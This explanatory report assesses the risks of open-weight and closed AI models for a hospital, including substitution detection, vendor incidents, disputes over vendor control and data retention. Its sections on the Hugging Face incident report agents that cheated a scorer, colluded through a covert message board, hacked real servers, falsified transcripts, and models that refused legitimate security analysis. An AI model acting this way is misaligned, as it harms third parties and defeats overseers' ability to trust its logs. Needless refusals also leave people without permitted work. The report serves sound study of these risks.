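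The new test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. When a different model answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test had no chance of detecting it after TokenRhythm recalibrated that test to allow for variation in honest services. However, in the setting closest to ordinary use, the new test never detected a one-in-ten substitution by an older Qwen release from the developer's own platform, although it detected the same release from another host 69% of the time.

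For the hospital, the main limitation is that the test needs the advertised model's weights, so the hospital can use it to check a company that hosts Kimi but not one that hosts Claude. A closed model's customer can detect a change by using the service's earlier answers as the reference in Gao and colleagues' test, but can't establish that the first version was the one advertised.

Someone who buys a closed model through a reseller can compare it with the vendor's official service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where American vendors don't sell. Eleven of 24 endpoints (each is one model served by one company) failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and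 colleagues caution that such tests support a suspicion that a reseller has substituted another model but don't prove it, and they make no claim about the sellers' intentions.

A determined vendor could defeat most of these methods. It could recognise likely test questions and answer only those with the advertised model, substitute another model too rarely for statistical tests to detect, or stop releasing the technical details that make testing easier. Cai and colleagues see secure hardware as the most robust remedy. The chip certifies which software and weights it is running, so the customer has to trust the chip's maker but doesn't have to take the vendor's word. In their test with a small Llama model, this reduced a busy server's throughput by less than 3%. A closed vendor could use it to prove that the weights hadn't changed without revealing them, but customers can't install it themselves.

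### How often services change

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints for changes every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one word fragment in return, along with the probabilities the model had given to the most likely fragments. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but even one more step of training shifts their averages. The researchers counted only large, sudden shifts and found 37.

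They report the results by company. Grouped by the kind of service, they look like this.

| Who served the model | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosts of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI's endpoints had changed as often as those of the open-weight hosts, the researchers would have seen about seven changes. So the closed models in this sample were more stable than open-weight models hosted by third parties, contrary to what many supporters of open weights would expect. Anthropic is missing from the sample because it doesn't reveal the probabilities. No company confirmed a particular change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't discuss details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

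Many services don't reveal the probabilities, but another method needs only the text of the answers. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given input in the same way. For a few inputs, though, two first words are almost exactly tied in probability, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used such inputs to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

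With this method, the hospital could monitor each endpoint hourly for about 50 cents a year. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this problem with statistics that accumulate evidence across checks.

Both of Chauvin's methods send inputs that no filter would flag. They could miss a vendor that redirected only requests about infectious diseases to another model, or one that redirected only a particular customer's requests, as a hostile vendor could in theory.

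### Changes that vendors have described

Vendors' own accounts of what went wrong fill some of these gaps, and they involve nearly every layer between the request and the answer.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o's weights in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in the company's tests and in a small user trial, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI edited the system instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

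At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised edit to the instructions for xAI's Grok, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to a company statement reprinted by VentureBeat. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit for a similar incident in February (The Decoder (2025)). An insider may therefore be able to alter a hosted model's behaviour with a few sentences of text, without training a backdoor into it. xAI now publishes Grok's instructions, but outsiders can't confirm that the published text is what Grok receives.

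Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 were faults in the systems that serve its models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained stray characters or broken code, and the software sometimes picked worse words than it should have (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September (Willison 2025, *Anthropic status*) and degraded 16% of requests to that model at its peak (Chauvin and colleagues). Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause. Many suspected that the company was saving money at busy times, which it flatly denied in the report Willison quotes. Nobody outside the company can check that denial, but the detailed account of the faults makes it more credible.

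The last case concerns routing and was mostly deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity and biology (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). People using the Claude app see a message when this happens, but customers whose software calls the model directly have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers the block. Its list of blocked subjects includes laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, so a hospital's pathology department might trigger the block often.

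Fable 5 also had an undisclosed safeguard against people who used its answers to train rival models, which altered the answers to suspicious requests. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that within days Anthropic apologised and made these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8 too. This is the clearest case here of a vendor deliberately and secretly giving some customers worse answers, even if the aim was to protect its own product.

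### What a snapshot promises

OpenAI's record in Chauvin and colleagues' table suggests that a vendor can keep its promise not to change the weights behind a snapshot. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have affected a customer on an older snapshot. But the promise doesn't necessarily cover filters, routing, the vendor's instructions or the software that runs the model, so using a snapshot would not have prevented the other three problems.

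Snapshots also expire, and vendors decide how long to keep them and how much warning to give. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model, and listed retirement dates no earlier than about a year after release. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs three months to test a replacement would have to start before the notice arrived.

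### Checksums and other people's servers

If the hospital runs the weights itself, it doesn't need this promise, because it can detect any change to the file by comparing cryptographic checksums. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different checksum, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum.

A matching checksum doesn't show that the file is benign, since a backdoored model has a valid checksum too. It also doesn't guarantee the same answers. Cai and colleagues ran two small models themselves and compared the answers with those from commercial hosts. None of the answers to 100 questions matched exactly, even with the randomness turned off. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and a small difference early in an answer can change the rest. The hospital should therefore also record its serving software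 versions, settings and own instructions, and repeat its tests when any of them changes.

On a domestic cloud, the hospital can't checksum the copy of the model that answers its requests, and open-weight hosts had about one suspected change per endpoint per year. Unlike customers of closed models, though, the hospital can audit that copy against the published weights. An audit by TokenRhythm's method cost less than 16 cents in requests and took a few minutes on a suitable chip. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about a hundred times larger than the models tested, so to audit it the hospital would probably have to rent a second set of machines for an hour or two.

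### Frozen models and updated ones

Supporters of closed models can fairly reply that stability isn't always good. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within about five days, and Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way. This is true of the developer, which can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, but an owner who has kept the previous file can go back to it the same day without asking anyone. The owner could also have copied OpenAI's first repair, which only changed the model's instructions.

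Detecting a problem is the harder part for a hospital that runs its own copy, because it relies on its own staff and whatever other users publish, whereas OpenAI had complaints from users all over the world within two days. The hospital also has to hear about each new way to hijack an agent, then build and test a defence, which a vendor does once for all its customers. Its frozen model will also lack information about drugs approved after its training unless the hospital supplies it.

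If the fault is in the weights and the hospital can't train it out, the hospital has to wait for the developer's next release. That release might fix the problem or bring new ones, as DeepSeek's more tightly censored R1-0528 did. It might also never come, because no foreign developer is obliged to give the hospital another free model. A closed vendor's customer also depends on the next release, and has less say over when to adopt it.

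Because the hospital has the weights, it can run a new version beside the old one on a few hundred past records, compare the letters, and switch when it is satisfied. A customer of a closed service can do this only while the vendor keeps both versions available. But this advantage is of little use to a hospital that has nobody to run the comparison. That hospital would be left with a model whose known weaknesses increase every month, and an updated service with occasional bad weeks is probably safer.

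## Two disputes over a domestic vendor's control

A vendor that runs a model also decides what customers may use it for. In 2026 this caused trouble for two organisations with far more technical skill than most hospitals. Hugging Face could not get American closed models to analyse an attack on its own servers. The US Department of Defense would not accept Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, and then declared the company a security risk.

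### How a test became an attack

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to exploit a known weakness in software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block such work so that it could see everything the models could do. It ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could still reach Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages.

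Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research later reconstructed what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how an agent with an impossible task discovered on 8 July that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders in Artifactory. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

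Most of the messages were about cheating. Within hours the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They looked for other people's ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked, and expected to find some on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flag, so the information they broke into another company to find could not have raised their scores.

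On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day it uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they could run commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part in all. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

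Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few refused to take part. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran a different one. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the same trick would fool hospital staff who supervise an agent by reading its logs.

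### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI traces this behaviour to ordinary training, in which agents sometimes earned higher rewards by cheating in increasingly elaborate ways and so became more likely to cheat again. The behaviour required no backdoor, and a customer who trusted OpenAI's intentions completely would still have been exposed to it.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing within days. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI says that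 its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running that system on these tests.

The implications for the product a hospital would buy are less clear. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside customers could use. OpenAI reports, from its own measurements, that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and system instructions. A hospital whose software called the model directly would use its own instructions, and perhaps its own harness, so it couldn't assume the same reduction.

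Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who spent six days at its offices. It could remove any non-public information from their report, although they write that the report notes every important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

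Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse the investigators access next time. The objection is fair, but the investigators did get more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. If a released open-weight model had been responsible, anyone could have rerun it under the same conditions without permission, but an unreleased prototype at Moonshot AI would have been as inaccessible as OpenAI's.

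Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's admission and found similar cases. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* describes the three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7 got into another company's production database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and the package stole credentials when another company ran it. An internal research model broke into a web application using a password from an exposed page and a flaw in how the application handled database queries.

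By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models therefore didn't have to break out to reach real systems. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Unlike in the OpenAI case, it found no attempt at concealment. A hospital could easily make the same mistake, for example by testing an agent on a practice system that someone had accidentally connected to live patient records.

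Schneier on Security says the attack on Hugging Face would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had been Chinese. Many people would probably also have taken the attack as proof of hostile intent, although the same training could produce the same behaviour in either country. Comparing developers by their known incidents can also mislead adopters, because a company that tests its models less, or publishes less about what it finds, will have a cleaner record.

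### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, too many for people to read quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent them to leading models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the vendors' safeguards blocked them. A later Hugging Face technical write-up, quoted by PromptArmor, says Claude Opus and Fable refused "a large part" of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help decipher the attackers' encrypted code and reconstruct what they had done. The analysis took hours rather than days.

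Running the model in-house also let Hugging Face avoid sending out the stolen passwords and access tokens referred to in the logs. If the American models had accepted the work, those credentials would have gone to another company during a security crisis.

Badly tuned filters don't fully explain the refusals, because an attacker and a defender may send exactly the same code and ask what it does. To tell them apart, a vendor has to find out who the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic both run schemes that give approved security teams access with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its scheme after the attack.

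PromptArmor reports that Anthropic's scheme covers its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that some security teams still encounter blocks on the covered models. PromptArmor sells software for monitoring AI vendors, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems. But any such scheme requires the customer to apply in advance and lets the vendor refuse.

Rob T. Lee helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security managers. On the SANS Institute's website, he advises them to test an open-weight model before they need one, because a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model they know will work. Hugging Face gives the same advice and adds that it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

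*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who used the incident to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. An obvious reason to limit them is that attackers would get the same help. CAISI's tests had shown that GLM-5.2 would work on attack software, and this also made it useful to Hugging Face's security team.

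Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself without a vendor's filters, and the model did not have to be Chinese. A hospital could now try Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo for the same purpose, though neither could be downloaded in July 2026. It would have to test them on this kind of work, because developers can also train a model to refuse, and those refusals stay in the weights when the vendor's filters are removed.

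### Why this was not a test for backdoors

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that GLM-5.2 could do one difficult job. A backdoored model would probably have done the job just as well, so the experience is almost no evidence of whether GLM-5.2 has a backdoor.

Hugging Face checked some of GLM-5.2's output by matching the reconstructed actions against records from its own platform. OpenAI's later report also describes the same two flaws in dataset processing that Hugging Face had identified, so GLM-5.2's output didn't badly mislead its users about how the attackers got in. But the two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

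The incident also couldn't show whether someone had tampered with GLM-5.2 to make it overlook intrusions by Chinese state hackers, the ones a tamperer would most likely want it to miss. A Chinese developer or official would have had no obvious reason to protect a group of OpenAI agents. A hospital's security team could look for this tampering with the kind of swap described earlier. They would take logs from several known attacks, replace the details that point to China with ones that point to Russia or a criminal gang, and see whether the model's analysis changed.

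Self-hosting also limited what a backdoor could have done. An organisation analysing an attack in this way should make sure the software around the model can't send data out, because the attackers' files may contain instructions for any AI model that reads them.

### Anthropic's contract with the military

The Pentagon knew what Anthropic wanted and objected to it. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about Chinese models, which is that their developers may have hidden aims.

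American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the military used its own versions, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The facts here come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the court treats nearly all of them as undisputed.

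Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

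Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing less about a planned operation than about who should have the final say. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

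Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### What Anthropic could change

The court case depended partly on what the vendor could do to the model after delivering it, a technical question that any customer of a closed model might ask.

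The government at first claimed that Anthropic could still access its models once they were running in military systems, which would have let it restrict or disable Claude during an operation it disapproved of. Anthropic replied that it had no such access and could not alter a deployed model without the military's permission. By the time of the August ruling, the government had largely dropped the claim, and the court found Anthropic's lack of access undisputed. One safeguard in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything or change the model's answers. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the military was doing with Claude.

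The government also feared what Anthropic might do before delivering a model. A vendor that disagrees with its customer could train a new version to refuse certain tasks, or to do them badly, without telling the customer. A promise about access after delivery wouldn't prevent this. The customer would be in the same position as someone who downloads a foreign model, except that it couldn't examine the weights. The government told the court that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", citing the company's public criticism as a reason.

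Its lawyers also referred repeatedly to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. The court saw no sign that the agency thought the restrictions malicious or even careless. The incident is poor evidence of sabotage, but it shows how general safeguards can obstruct legitimate medical work, so a hospital should pay attention to it.

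Still, the fear of undisclosed changes has some basis, because Anthropic included a hidden safeguard against copying in Fable 5. But it released that model three months after the designation, so the safeguard can't have justified the Pentagon's decision.

Two facts count against applying this fear to Anthropic in particular. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any closed vendor could tamper with its model in the same way. Anthropic had also stated its two limits openly, argued for them in months of emails, and offered to help the military move to another vendor. A company planning sabotage would have found it easier to agree to the new terms and say nothing. Open disagreement over a contract is therefore weak evidence of secret tampering, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic would never do it, and a military has reason to be more cautious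 than most customers.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue twice, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies to the military's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on federal purchasing. A company excluded under the 2018 act can take its case directly to that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

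The laws define the risk similarly, as sabotage or the malicious addition of unwanted functions, but § 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while § 4713 concerns sabotage by "any person". An American company with no foreign allegiance fits more easily under § 4713.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
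| Early ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's conduct also didn't suggest that it feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. The Pentagon was still negotiating with the company immediately afterwards, and by August the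 government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

In Lin's view, the military was free to choose a vendor other than Claude's. The Yale Journal on Regulation similarly notes that the military could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. But Lin found the much broader attempt to punish the company illegal.

The government's lawyers had already narrowed the § 3252 designation considerably. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this last use by other means, but exempting code for such sensitive systems from the designation suggests that officials did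 not seriously expect Claude to sabotage the military.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic from the beginning. Its *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the § 4713 designation in force while the case continued. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

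The two rulings can both stand because they concern different designations under different laws, but they seem to reflect different views of the technology. Lin gave great weight to the fact that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery. Someone more concerned with the training of the next version could accept that fact and still conclude that the vendor has great influence. Every other closed vendor has the same influence, so how much it should count against one company depends on whether the government has good reason to distrust that company more than the rest. Lin examined the government's reasons and found that they rested only on Anthropic's opinions.

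On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, updated on 16 November, lists no later decision among its documents.

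### Which of a vendor's powers count as risks

Anthropic, Hugging Face and the Pentagon were all dealing with American companies, but that didn't settle whether they could rely on each other. They disagreed mostly about what a vendor should be able to refuse. The Pentagon saw Anthropic's two prohibitions as a veto over military decisions. A city government worried that its police might misuse an AI system could see the same prohibitions as a good reason to choose Anthropic, but it would want a way to enforce them, which the military contract lacked.

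Open weights would have removed some of the Pentagon's difficulties, though a licence might still have prohibited certain uses. The Pentagon would also have had to find a good enough model from a developer it trusted more than Anthropic, and the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

For some adopters, the more immediate danger came from their own government. The president's order covered every federal agency and allowed six months to phase Claude out. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital that used Claude for discharge letters would have had to start looking for a replacement because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance. The order did not cover private hospitals, but the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could affect them. According to Forlini, those controls followed reports that someone had got around Fable's safeguards. The vendor did not want to cut off its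 customers in either case.

The hospital has no interest in autonomous weapons, but it might worry that a model would refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, overdoses or the malicious code in a ransomware attack. Before signing a contract, it could test each model with a few dozen such questions and ask the closed vendors in writing how quickly they would lift a mistaken block. It could also keep a tested open-weight model available for cases where a vendor would take too long.

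## Where the adopter's data goes

A psychiatrist sends the American hospital a letter about a patient she is treating for alcohol dependence. He is an engineer at a defence company, so a foreign intelligence service could use the letter to blackmail him. The hospital wants a model to summarise the letter, and where that model runs determines who else gets a copy.

| Arrangement | Who can read the letter | Who stores it | Which state can demand it, and from whom |
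|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer's own service | Hospital staff, the developer, its group companies and their suppliers | The hospital, and the developer in China | The US, from the hospital; China, from the developer |
| Chinese weights on the hospital's offline machines | Hospital staff | The hospital | The US, from the hospital |
| Chinese weights on an American cloud | Hospital staff and, in principle, the cloud company | The hospital, and the cloud company if it keeps logs | The US, from either |
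| American closed service | Hospital staff and, in some cases, the vendor's staff | The hospital, and the vendor, often for 30 days | The US, from either |
| Closed weights in the hospital's isolated facility | Hospital staff | The hospital | The US, from the hospital |

The hospital has the original data in every case, so American authorities can always demand it from the hospital, which then knows about the demand and can object. If the authorities go to a cloud company or vendor instead, a court can forbid that company to tell the hospital.

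### A Chinese developer's own service

DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China and keeps what they type for as long as they have an account. It can use this text to train its models and can share it with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. It also tells users not to submit health information. Lithuania's data protection regulator, the SDPI, warned residents in early 2025 that institutions in other countries might gain access to what they entered.

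The hospital probably couldn't use this service legally. American health privacy law requires a hospital to have a suitable contract with any company that handles patient records for it. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted deals that give Chinese companies health data on more than 10,000 Americans. But a doctor in a hurry could still paste the letter into DeepSeek's app.

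Adopters' data is at risk from poor security as well as from governments. In January 2025 the security company Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing secret keys and users' conversations in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. It is unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had found it first.

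The text may also go to companies the user has never heard of. Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that DeepSeek blocked transfers to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, only after South Korea's privacy regulator intervened.

### What Chinese law lets the state demand

People who worry about the Chinese government's access to data usually cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. It obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help.

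Specialists disagree about how far the duty extends. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, thought the law created broad new obligations to help with intelligence gathering and left their limits vague. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun disputed such readings in a declaration that Huawei submitted to the American telecommunications regulator in 2018. They argued that the agencies must respect companies' lawful rights and that the law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found this unconvincing. He thought the statute's wording matters less than the fact that no one could stop the government from exceeding it.

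The dispute over Article 7's reach hardly matters for the psychiatrist's letter, because DeepSeek and its servers are both in China. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law separately requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Article 7's reach matters more for a Chinese company that serves foreigners from, say, Singapore, and for anyone estimating how likely a developer is to obey an official order to plant a backdoor, which self-hosting can't prevent.

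### What offline use stops

If the hospital runs the Chinese model on machines with no outside connection, the developer never receives the letter and so can't disclose it. Hugging Face kept its attack logs in-house in much the same way.

Weights can't send data by themselves, but a download also contains code. According to Christakis, the official configuration of DeepSeek-R1 requires users to turn on a setting that lets Python code supplied with the model run on their machines. The security company Protect AI found nothing wrong with the official R1 weights, but it found versions modified by other people that could run any code their makers chose when loaded. Hugging Face lists more than 1,000 derivatives of R1. Such code could damage files on any machine, but it could send the adopter's data to a stranger only if the machine was online.

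Giving an agent network access brings back the risk that data will leak. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) showed that an agent built on open weights can secretly send out a user's credentials while its replies mention only the work the user asked for. The hospital should therefore let an agent reach only the addresses it needs, and enforce this with a firewall outside the agent's control, because an instruction to the model would not be enough.

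Offline use also leaves the letter exposed to curious staff and to anyone who breaks into the hospital's network. A large vendor may well protect its servers better than the hospital protects its own. But the hospital has to protect its patient records whichever model it chooses, so one more machine adds little risk if staff secure it, including its logs and backups, as carefully as the rest. Logs and backups are easy to forget and may contain every letter the model has summarised.

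### The same weights on an American cloud

If the model runs on an American cloud, the letter goes to the cloud company rather than to China. Amazon, for instance, offers DeepSeek models through its Bedrock service and promises not to pass customers' text to the models' developers. Ordinary cloud machines have to decrypt the letter to process it, so an administrator with enough access could in principle read it from memory. Whether the cloud company also stores a copy depends on the service and its settings. Many hospitals already keep patient records with such companies, so using a model on the same cloud changes little for them.

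### How long closed vendors keep text

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train its models on text sent by a customer's software unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep requests or answers after processing them.

OpenAI must approve each customer for this option, and can later withdraw it for particular models by giving written notice. If it does, it keeps the text in encrypted logs, which its staff don't read unless the law requires it. When investigating a severe risk, it may instead keep text its software flags and let staff read it. The option never covers some features. For example, if the hospital uploads the letter to OpenAI's file store instead of putting the text in the request, the letter stays there until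 someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the hospital has set.

Vendors have a safety reason to keep customers' text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI was testing a system that looks for such patterns without keeping the text. Anthropic had instead required business customers to accept 30 days' retention if they wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic soon let eligible businesses use Fable 5 temporarily without retention, and planned a programme under which they would store the records themselves.

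A hospital therefore has to check the terms for the exact model and features it will use. It also has to trust the vendor to follow them, because it can't inspect the vendor's servers to see whether the letter is still there.

### A lawsuit over other people's data

A court may order a vendor to keep the letter when it intended to delete it, even in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the adopter. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It also covered organisations whose software called OpenAI's models directly, unless they had zero retention, so OpenAI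 would have kept an ordinary software customer's medical letters.

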